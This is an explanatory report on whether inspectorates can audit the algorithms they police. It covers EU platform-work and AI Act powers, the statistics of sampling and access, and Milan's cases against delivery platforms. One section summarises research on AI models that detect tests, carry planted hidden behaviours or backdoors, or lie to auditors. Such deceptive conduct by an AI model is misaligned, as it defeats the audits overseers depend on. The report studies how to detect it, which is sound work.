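# Can Existing Inspectorates Audit the Algorithms They Are Assigned to Police?

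## Which inspectorates police algorithms and what they are asked to find

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. To justify the fine, the regulators had to show that software had made the decisions and that the law did not allow this. Because a company can challenge such a fine in court, they also needed evidence that would hold up before a judge. Regulators of workplaces, banks, vehicles and medicine now face similar work, but most of them acquired their staff and legal powers to inspect other things, such as payrolls and brakes.

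An inspectorate is a public body with legal power to examine firms in one sector, or under one law, and to punish them or refer them to someone who can. Labour inspectorates check pay, hours and safety at work. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law, which in the European Union is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Other inspectorates oversee aircraft, lenders or medical devices. All of them now encounter algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people or machines, from a fixed formula that ranks couriers to a model trained on millions of examples.

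Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. Delivery apps are the best-known case, but the practice is much wider. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) summarises an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers. On average, 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used at least one such tool, compared with 90% in the United States. The managers reported this themselves, and the tool was often ordinary shift-scheduling software.

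### How an inspection works

A 1947 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, sets out the basic powers of labour inspectors. It lets them enter a workplace without warning at any hour, question the employer and staff in private, and demand to see the books.

Other inspectorates follow much the same sequence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, sets it out in unusual detail for investigations by the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can request information, which a company may decline to provide, or require it by formal decision. A misleading answer to either can bring a fine. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms during the inspection.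 If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

The office then sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the file, apart from confidential material, and may offer commitments, which the office can make binding instead of ruling against it. Otherwise the office can order changes, impose a fine, and add penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

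A labour inspector who visits a restaurant goes through a shorter version of the same steps, ending in a report and perhaps a fine that the owner can contest. Software makes the middle steps harder. An inspector can photograph a locked fire exit, but a ranking formula may run on servers in another country and may have changed since the worker complained, and the staff in the office may not understand it. Two of the AI Office's powers address these problems. It can order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them, and it can require the company to keep the relevant data.

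### The four tasks of an audit

An audit is an examination that establishes what a system does, compares it with a legal rule, and leaves evidence that would stand up in court. Somebody then has to check that the company fixed the problem. That makes four tasks:

1. Find out what the system does: which data go in, what decision comes out, and whom it affects.
2. Compare that with a rule.
3. Prove it, with evidence that survives an appeal.
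4. Check the remedy, meaning whether the changed system now complies.

An audit succeeds when it gets through all four. It can do well on three and still fail.

An EU rule requires a human being to make any decision to suspend a platform worker's account. An inspector first needs to learn whether accounts close automatically when, say, a rating drops below some threshold. Even if they don't, the company may have an employee approve each suspension with a click. Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, describes the reviewers whom the rules call for as qualified staff with regular training and the authority to overturn the software's decisions. The inspector therefore has to judge whether the click was a decision. A log in which one employee approved hundreds of suspensions within a few minutes might prove that it wasn't, provided that the inspector copied the log before the company deleted it.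 If the company promises genuine review from now on, someone has to read the new logs later, by which time the developers may have updated the system many times.

Checking an algorithm against a rule can also go wrong when its formula looks neutral. In 2020 a Bologna court ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised its couriers. The company's system cut their access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount. An inspector who checked only whether the software worked as designed would have found nothing wrong. Seeing that the offence lay in treating a strike like any other absence takes knowledge of labour law.

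### Platform work: two authorities for one app

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws to the same effect. According to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), labour inspectorates had no access to information on how the platforms' algorithms worked before the directive. National authorities lacked easy access even to figures on how many people worked through platforms and on what terms.

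The Directive is based on the EU's powers over working conditions and personal data, and supervision is split the same way. Article 24 puts data protection authorities in charge of the rules on algorithms in Articles 7 to 11, so far as personal data are concerned. They can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Articles 7 to 11 ban platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. They also require platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor and evaluate them, to assess the effects of those systems at least every two years, and to reply in writing to requests for review within two weeks.

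Labour and social protection authorities, along with the courts, deal with most of the rest. They have to find out whether a rider who is self-employed on paper is really an employee, and whether pressure from the app endangers workers' health. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment and the platform has to prove otherwise. Each country decides which facts count, but an app that assigns orders and punishes refusals is a fairly good sign of control, so the software can be evidence as well as the thing under inspection.

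The data rules protect everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed, but the Directive's health and safety protections cover only people in an employment relationship. A labour inspector may therefore have to settle a rider's status before examining the algorithm, while a data protection authority can examine it directly but has no say over wages or hours. Under Article 24, the two authorities must cooperate and exchange information, including what they collect during inspections, but how well they do so depends on them.

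The Directive also requires platforms to describe their automated systems to national authorities on request. Platforms must supply figures on how many people work for them and under what contracts, and labour and social protection authorities can ask for clarification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*. A Czech draft law would go further by requiring every platform that employs workers in the country to register with the State Labour Inspection Office, wherever the company is incorporated, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026).

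Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia complied in part. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

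Inspectors in most of the EU therefore still work largely with older law. The Dutch regulators did too when they fined Uber, more than three months before the Directive's deadline. Since 2018 the GDPR has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and data protection authorities can enforce that right without waiting for the Directive.

### The AI Act: sector by sector

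The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly, without national laws to implement it. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI in a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act borrows its enforcement from product safety law and treats AI systems much as older rules treat toys or lifts. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, inspect the systems.

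*Article 74*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mostly assigns oversight to regulators that already cover each sector. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger share of that oversight.

| Where the AI system is used | Who inspects it by default |
|---|---|
| Products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | The authority that already checks that product |
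| Financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| Policing, border control, courts and elections | The data protection authority, or a body that meets the same legal conditions |
| Hiring and managing workers, education | Whichever authority the member state designates |
| Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, or part of a very large online platform | The AI Office, with exceptions for the first group |

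Cars and aircraft stay largely under their own safety laws, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery to that side of the line as well.

The row on hiring and managing workers matters most for labour inspectorates, because the Act gives them no automatic role there. A government may designate its labour inspectorate or another body. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists national contact points that include a communications regulator in Lithuania, a consumer protection centre in Latvia and a cybersecurity agency in Italy. Other bodies may carry out the inspections. Still, the authority that examines a hiring tool may know little about employment law, and a body with that expertise may have to request the tool's documentation. The amended Act partly provides for this by letting bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain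 documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

Article 70 of the AI Act, as amended (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act*), requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and people. Each authority must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Governments must reassess the need every year and report to the Commission every two years. The article sets no minimum number of staff, and each government is the first to judge whether its own provision is adequate.

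Under general EU market surveillance law, authorities can already make unannounced visits, and they can buy a product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do both remotely for AI. Developers of high-risk systems must also give them full access to the documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. Authorities can get the source code only if they give reasons, need it to judge whether the system complies, and have already exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

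That list covers much of how a developer built the system but omits outcome data, the records of the decisions a system made and whom they affected. The bank or employer that uses the software often holds these records. An authority would have to demand them under its general powers, which the Act extends to firms that use AI as well as firms that build it. An inspector checking whether a hiring tool rejected older applicants could well find the employer's records more useful than the training data.

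### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before that date. Listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were not ready.

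Article 74 took effect in August 2026 as planned. National authorities therefore have the right to inspect high-risk systems more than a year before those systems must meet any high-risk requirement. In the meantime, they can enforce the Act's bans, most of which have applied since February 2025.

The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose an inspector in 2029 examines a private employer's hiring tool that the developer launched in 2026. The inspector must first reconstruct the tool's version history and decide whether any update changed the design significantly. If none did, the high-risk rules do not apply, however the tool treats applicants, though privacy and discrimination law still would.

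### The United States and the new ILO convention

The United States has no federal counterpart to either EU law. Its agencies mostly apply older sector-specific laws to software. The road safety regulator investigates driver-assistance systems under a 1966 vehicle safety act. A law from the 1970s requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Exceptions include New York City's 2021 law on bias audits of hiring tools.

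This approach is practical because the rules already apply, so no one has to wait until 2027. But the older statutes sometimes contain no rule that fits. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. No federal statute requires a human to make the decision to deactivate a worker. A federal inspector could find out exactly how the software deactivated those workers and still have no rule to judge it against.

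In June 2026 the ILO adopted its first convention on platform work, which Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify. Like other ILO conventions, it binds only the countries that ratify it. The ILO does not inspect companies itself, so those countries' national authorities would have to enforce it.

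## What theory and experiments say an auditor can learn from each kind of access

The EU's laws on platform work and AI variously entitle inspectors to a written description of an automated system, a company's records, a data set, and occasionally the source code. Computer scientists have studied how much an auditor can learn from each, mostly through simulated audits. They build or pick a system whose faults they already know, limit what the auditor can see, and count how often the auditor gets the right answer.

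### Documents and interviews

Most inspections start with manuals, contracts, impact assessments and an interview with the manager who set the system's threshold. These sources are most useful for checking whether a system complies with a rule, because many rules concern procedure. For example, an inspector can establish from documents alone that a platform never carried out the assessment of its algorithm's effects that the Platform Work Directive requires.

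Documents also help an inspector decide what to test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They point out that a developer's internal test reports let auditors concentrate on whatever the developer did not examine. The reports also show how the company reacted to what it found.

But a document describes the system as it was intended, perhaps several versions ago, and a manager may be sincerely wrong about how it works. Neither documents nor managers' accounts can prove what the software does today or that a promised repair works.

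### Records held by the people affected

Couriers keep screenshots, pay slips and suspension notices. Under the GDPR they can also ask the company for a copy of their personal data. An inspector can collect much of this evidence before the company knows about the inspection and use it to prove an individual case.

Complaints are weaker evidence of how the system treats everyone. People who complain are not a random sample, and a courier who lost a shift has no record of who got it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a similar case, that of a rejected job applicant. The applicant has the rejection and some sign of a disparity, but the employer holds the system and the records that would prove the claim.

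Some auditors have tried to make up for missing access by rebuilding the system. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net rebuilt a fraud-detection model that the family allowance fund used. The paper also simulates audits of a model that predicts reoffending. Auditors who had people's data and knew the type of model, but could not see its decisions, needed about 2.6 times as much data as auditors who could. A company could still object in court that the copy is not its system.

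### Outcome data

An inspector can complete the first three tasks with outcome data when the legal question is about effects. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Claimants usually show this with statistics. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the common test, the four-fifths rule, under which a practice is suspect if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

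Such an audit can be very simple. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The institute could not query the model and had only tables comparing past decisions for men and women, according to Zaccour and colleagues. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Zaccour and colleagues also found that such tables stay reliable after a company adds random noise to protect privacy, if they cover more than about 5,000 people. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for a large company to withhold them.

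The number of records an inspector needs to check depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in a share p of decisions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an app closes an account without any human review in 1 of every 1,000 suspensions. An inspector would need to check about 3,000 random suspensions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, and checking 300 would give only a 26% chance. An inspector who checks 3,000 and finds none can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 suspensions, but not that it never happens.

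Comparing two groups takes more. Suppose that a lender approves 10% of applicants from one group and 8% from another, which is exactly the four-fifths line. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it exists. With rates of 0.10 and 0.08, n is about 3,200 per group. With 500 per group, the auditor would detect the gap only about one time in five.

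The required sample size depends heavily on the approval rates. If the lender approved 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the ratio would be the same, but about 385 people per group would be enough. Unequal group sizes raise the total. If the group with the 8% rate makes up one in 20 applicants, the auditor needs about 31,000 applications. A small employer won't have that many, and an inspector who pools several years of records may be mixing several versions of the software.

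Too little data can also mislead an auditor about which group a model disadvantages. In one simulation by Zaccour and colleagues, the model had a true gap of seven percentage points between Black and white people. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, the group that was actually better off appeared to be disadvantaged.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, so the burden of proof determines who benefits from thin data. If the law presumes that a company complies, the company does best by releasing as little as possible, whereas a presumption of breach gives it a strong reason to hand over its records. New York City's law on bias audits, for example, calls for enough data to be "statistically significant" but does not specify which presumption applies. A fair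 system might never produce a significant result, however much data the employer supplied, because such tests can reject a presumption of fairness but cannot confirm it.

Outcome data rarely show why a gap exists, so an employer can offer an innocent explanation that the inspector cannot rebut. Checking a remedy with outcome data is also slow, because the inspector has to wait for enough new decisions.

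### Black-box queries

With black-box access, an auditor submits cases of their own choosing, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and sees the results. An inspector with this access to Deliveroo's ranking system might have entered one absence for a strike and one unexplained absence, and shown that both brought the same penalty.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access. Queries test the actual system, whereas training data or methods are less direct evidence because the same data or method can produce many different models. Auditors can run queries before a product launches, and doing so does not expose the company's code. They can also repeat the same test after the company rebuilds its software, which makes queries particularly useful for checking a remedy.

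Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of. Queries can reveal a failure but seldom its cause, and the auditor cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 3,000-case calculation makes one such assumption, that the tested cases are drawn at random from those the system will meet in use. A fault with a rare trigger may never appear in them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also notes that limits on how fast evaluators may send queries can prevent statistically significant results.

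Cen and Alur reply that many legal questions concern only outcomes. New York's law covers a hiring tool's effect, not the process behind it, and a sample of decisions is enough to estimate selection rates. They doubt that an auditor with a realistic pool of applicants needs more than black-box access. They accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or explain why a particular person was rejected. The two papers' positions are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and the kind of access an inspectorate needs depends mostly on what its law forbids.

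### Source code and model internals

If a system is a fixed formula, an auditor may be able to tell what it does by reading the code. But a trained model's code can be short and ordinary, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which may run into the billions.

With access to the weights, auditors can also use a model's internals to search efficiently for inputs that make it fail, using algorithms that Casper and colleagues describe. Auditors can train the model further, which can bring out abilities that the developer tried to remove, and they can study what it represents internally. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. Queries can only provide more examples of its answers, but if nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative from liberal users, that is much stronger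 evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter them according to their politics.

Later experiments give a more mixed picture. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it had and how large it was. They set three tasks:

- **Measuring a gap between two groups.** Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor was large enough to use them. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer.
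- **Detecting substituted answers.** Here a developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only yes-or-no outputs stayed at about 0.5 however much data they had. Access to raw scores and inner layers added roughly 0.2 on average.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** One inner layer provided nearly all the benefit. With full access and the most data, auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

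In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in 56 language models and set an AI agent to find them. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one that used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised that to 58%. Tools that read the models' internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools, and one cut the success rate to 22%. The agent sometimes underused a tool or could not separate signal from noise in the tool's output.

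An earlier experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), is often cited on the other side. Four teams investigated a model without knowing its secret aim. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the aim, and the team limited to queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show how much the weights alone contributed.

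The AI Act requires inspectors to try tests on data and documents before they ask for source code. Given these findings, that order does little to hinder an inspector investigating unequal outcomes. If an inspector suspects that a company is faking its answers, however, the order delays the most useful evidence, and the authority would do well to argue early that the other tests are insufficient.

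Even full access has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious developer can, in some settings, hide a fault from someone who has a complete description of the model. Companies also guard such details closely, as traders did when a US regulator sought their source code. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors already work on site.

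### Training data and development records

Some rules govern data, such as the ban on processing platform workers' private conversations, and an auditor can check compliance most directly by looking at what went into the system. Development records can also show where a fault came from and whether the company knew. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

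Such records cannot establish how the finished system behaves, for the reason Cen and Alur give. They are more helpful once a company says it has fixed something. An auditor who has the old and new versions of the model and the data used for the repair can see what changed.

### When the audited company influences the evidence

An inspector can generalise from a random sample because every case had the same chance of selection. If the company picks 3,000 clean cases instead, the inspector learns only that those cases are clean. Queries can also mislead, because a company that can recognise a test can apply one rule to the auditor and another to everyone else, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. Some AI models now show signs of detecting tests, though their developers did not design them to.

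*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a company could doctor its sample without being caught by a regulator that used seven statistical tests to compare it with the full data. In a bank fraud data set, one group's positive rate was 0.35 of the other's. A doctored sample a tenth the size of the full data showed perfect equality and passed all seven tests. With a sample twice as large, the highest ratio the researchers could reach was 0.80. Only about 1% of the records in that data set were positive, so changing a few of them could shift the ratio substantially. In an employment data set, doctoring the sample raised the ratio only from 0.30 to 0.37.

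They recommend that auditors choose the sample themselves, insist on large samples and keep the right to see all the data. An inspector with the full data can calculate the ratio directly. One way to get that data is a live query, a search of the company's working database in front of inspectors, which the Italian data protection authority used at Glovo.

A company can also pass an honest audit and then change the system. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far it could then widen the gap in approval rates between two groups if it must keep its answers only on the cases the auditor saw. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the system approves 600 from the favoured group and 400 from the other. The company could widen the gap by approving the 400 it had refused in the first group and refusing the 400 it had approved in the second, 800 changes in all.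 An auditor who checks 300 of those cases blocks 300 of the changes. The other 500 can still widen the gap by 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50 percentage points, from 20 to 70. This is a worst case, in which the company can decide on each person separately. In the paper's experiments with ordinary models, companies had less room to widen the gap, but a larger audit never removed that room entirely.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) connects the difficulty of auditing a model to its capacity, roughly how complicated a pattern it can fit, and calls for regulators to have more than black-box access. Auditors can also use a source that the company does not control. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies only on a company's official test interface cannot detect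 a substitute system that passes the fairness test. They then add a second source, such as what ordinary users see, and count the mismatches. The sources need not match perfectly. In their experiment, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy and detected the manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate the normal rate of mismatch from outside data, because a company that supplied the figure could pass off its manipulation as noise.

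Though weak on their own, the couriers' screenshots and pay slips could serve as such a source. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) reaches the related result that an auditor with prior knowledge is harder to fool. It adds that a single audit still has limited value, since a platform can change its model the next day.

### From simulated audits to real inspections

In all these experiments, the auditor gets the promised data on time and in a usable format, and nobody deletes logs, claims trade secrecy or appeals for three years. Goyal and colleagues' classifiers for the first two tasks take only five inputs each, and the researchers know the true answer. Zaccour and colleagues assume that the records include each person's race, but real records often don't, and New York's rules forbid auditors from estimating it.

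A simulation can measure a gap in approval rates, but it cannot predict whether a judge will accept the employer's reason for the gap or exclude a file that an inspector had no right to copy. A method that detects manipulation 70% of the time may justify further investigation, but would be weak support for a fine.

The theory can also be too pessimistic. It often assumes that a company can deceive auditors with unlimited skill and no risk, but a real company has employees who may talk, and the AI Act exposes it to a fine for a misleading answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to get deeper access. Most academics and journalists do need that cooperation, but a labour inspector can arrive unannounced and demand the company's records. No laboratory study has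 measured how much these powers help an audit.

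## Inspection records: Italian labour inspectors and the delivery platforms

Labour inspectors in Milan have used these powers on delivery platforms in a case that has run for more than five years. On 24 February 2021 they served reports on Just Eat, Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo. The reports covered more than 60,000 riders who had worked across Italy between January 2016 and October 2020.

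The Milan office of the labour inspectorate worked with the labour unit of the Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, and with two public bodies that collect money from employers: INPS, the social security institute, and INAIL, which insures people against accidents at work. The Milan public prosecutor's office coordinated the criminal side. The national labour inspectorate, the Ispettorato Nazionale del Lavoro, announced in *Assicurate tutele del lavoro subordinato per 60.000 riders* (2021) that an investigation had for the first time protected all the riders rather than just one worker. Earlier cases included lawsuits by individuals, such as a Glovo rider whom a Palermo court recognised as an employee in 2020.

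### From the app's workflow to a legal class

Italian law has a category between employment and self-employment, which lawyers call "hetero-organised" work. Under Article 2 of Legislative Decree 81 of 2015, employment rules also apply to people who are self-employed on paper if they do the work mainly in person and continuously, and the client organises how they do it. The inspectors had to show that the platform decided how a delivery was done, but not that a manager gave the riders orders.

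Much of the inspectors' evidence came from questionnaires that riders filled in, according to Di Nino (2023), a Milan labour consultant. The rest of their reasoning was based on how the app worked. Rossi (2024), in *Il rapporto di lavoro dei riders*, lists the five steps that inspectors traced on one platform. The rider accepts the order, reports arriving at the restaurant, reports collecting the food, reports arriving at the customer's address, and confirms the delivery. The app recorded each step, and the company could later use the records for statistics.

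The inspectors found a similar degree of control around these steps. The system chose a rider for each order based on the rider's position and type of vehicle, the restaurant and the customer. Riders had to contact the company's staff even about trivial technical problems. They booked time slots to get work, and their access depended on their reliability and how often they had worked at peak times. Deliveroo called this rating an excellence score. The Ispettorato Nazionale del Lavoro said that riders who did not fit in with the model lost access to work and to the better-paid hours.

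The inspectors did not need the source code for any of this, because the legal question was who organised the work, and the app showed its instructions to every rider. They needed to know that a ranking existed and that low-ranked riders got less work, but not how many points riders lost for a missed shift. If they had been asked whether the score treated sick riders worse than others, questionnaires would have been much weaker evidence.

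The inspectorate also concluded that all four companies used the same standard model, so the same reasoning could support all four reports. The inspectors ordered the companies to tell riders about their rights as employees and to pay them the difference in wages. They referred the breaches of health and safety law to the prosecutor.

### The €68 million demand in court

On 8 April 2021 Deliveroo received a second report, with a bill for €68,160,875.05 in unpaid contributions, most of it for INPS, according to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that studies working conditions. Deliveroo sued, and the Milan labour court ruled on 19 October 2023, in judgment no. 3237/2023.

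The inspectorate first argued that Deliveroo could not challenge the report, because it was only a step in a procedure and did not itself force anyone to pay. The court disagreed, reasoning that the labour inspectorate, INPS and INAIL had based one report on one set of facts, so a single case against all three would avoid contradictory judgments. Rossi, a labour inspector writing in a personal capacity, thinks the court was wrong about this. Either way, joint inspection lets the agencies share their evidence but also allows a single judgment to undo the work of all of them.

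Deliveroo argued that its riders were free because they chose whether, when and where to work, could refuse any order without penalty, picked their own routes, used their own phones and bikes, and could work for competitors. It said the excellence score affected only who could book future slots first.

The court heard witnesses and divided the relationship into two phases. Riders were free to decide whether to make themselves available. But once they had booked a slot, they had to log in within 15 minutes of its start, and once they had accepted an order, the platform tracked them by GPS and prescribed each step. A self-employed courier could have collected several orders and planned the trip without reporting each stage. The court therefore applied Article 2 and upheld the inspectors' classification. Deliveroo's account of the score did not help it much, since the court counted the score's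 effect on slot bookings as one sign of control. Some testimony also contradicted that account.

However, the court rejected the inspectors' calculation of the contributions Deliveroo owed. The inspectors had taken the daily pay of a fifth-level worker in the national logistics agreement and assumed full-time hours. They relied on a rule that allows a court to declare a job full-time, at the worker's request, if nobody can prove that the parties agreed on part-time work. The court held that this rule did not suit people who were free to decide how much to work, and that Deliveroo owed contributions only for the hours riders had worked, counted from login to logout each day.

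A rider who logged in for two hours on a Friday evening, for example, would have counted as working a full day, roughly four times the real figure. The companies had also complained that the inspectors reclassified people who had hardly worked, or who had signed a contract and never made a delivery. The same freedom had failed as a defence against the classification, but it succeeded as an objection to the method of calculation.

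The inspectors had understood the system correctly but had relied on a legal presumption when they needed records of hours. They could establish how the app worked from outside the company, but they also needed outcome data, in this case login and logout times for thousands of riders over almost five years, and riders' memories are a poor substitute for those records.

Judgment no. 3239/2023, on Uber Eats, reached the same conclusions. It concerned 2020 and 2021, according to ANSA's *Deliveroo and Uber must pay contributions to riders* (2023), and Uber Eats had left Italy by the time of the judgment. Nobody had yet calculated the total the two companies owed, but Blitz quotidiano's *Deliveroo e Uber Eats devono pagare i contributi all’Inps* put it at possibly tens of millions of euros.

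Deliveroo said it would certainly appeal, according to L'Indipendente's *I riders battono le piattaforme in tribunale* (2023). Eurofound's entry on the case, dated April 2025, still describes only the first-instance judgment. But the Milan court's legal reasoning followed a 2020 judgment on the delivery company Foodora by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a trade union handbook, lists a further Cassation judgment, of 31 October 2025, that confirmed protection for Glovo riders.

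### Judicial control in 2026

Five years after the 2021 reports, Foodinho still treated its riders as self-employed. The reports covered only work up to October 2020. Rossi expected platforms to remove every reference to outside organisation of the work from their contracts to avoid the cost of employing people. Inspectors would need a fresh inspection to show that the new arrangement broke the same rule.

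In February 2026 the Milan prosecutor Paolo Storari and the Carabinieri's labour unit accused Foodinho of *caporalato*, the crime of exploiting workers in need, which Italians associate with gangmasters on farms. The company was placed under judicial control. In this procedure, a court-appointed administrator works alongside the managers to end an unlawful situation (Il Post, *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario*, 2026).

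Investigators took evidence from 41 riders in the first phase, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo*. The riders described working nine or ten hours a day, at least six days a week. A forensic analysis of the devices they used to connect to Glovo's app confirmed their accounts. The prosecutors alleged that pay was up to 76.95% below the poverty line and up to 81.62% below the sector's collective agreement. Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026) gives the average payment as €2.50 per delivery.

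Glovo did not control the phones, so the investigators could use them to check what the riders said without asking the company for anything. But 41 people are about one in a thousand of the 40,000 riders Foodinho had in Italy. A random sample of that size, with every rider in it underpaid, would have been enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 93% of all riders were underpaid. Eurofound counts 39 migrant workers among the witnesses, however, so the group was probably not random and was weak evidence of how common exploitation was.

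The judge, Roberto Crepaldi, confirmed the control order. He told Foodinho to "introduce an algorithm" that could guarantee an income compatible with the constitution, which entitles workers to enough pay for a free and dignified life. The company also had to recalculate the wages it had paid so far. He wrote that even self-employed riders were entitled to a minimum hourly rate based on national collective agreements. Glovo responded that it aimed to improve its standards and would keep talking to the authorities.

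Prima Pagina News' *Deliveroo come Glovo* (2026) reports that Deliveroo, like Glovo before it, was placed under judicial control on 25 February. Its 20,000 riders allegedly earned €3 to €5 per delivery and about €1,000 a month, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The gip of Milan validates the judicial control of Deliveroo*. The judge again confirmed the order. He wrote that most riders earned less than the national agreement provides, despite "claiming to work" far more than a normal week. That phrase suggests that he relied on the riders' own estimates, so hours were still the weak point in the evidence. Deliveroo said that it complied fully with Italian law and would cooperate.

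### Checking Glovo's new pay formula

An order to guarantee lawful hourly pay has little effect until someone decides which hours count. Glovo's plan raised the minimum from €10 to €14 an hour and from €2.50 to €3 per delivery. In June 2026 the company asked the judge to lift the control, which Storari opposed in an opinion dated 18 August. His technical consultants had studied about a month of the new system's operation, according to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*.

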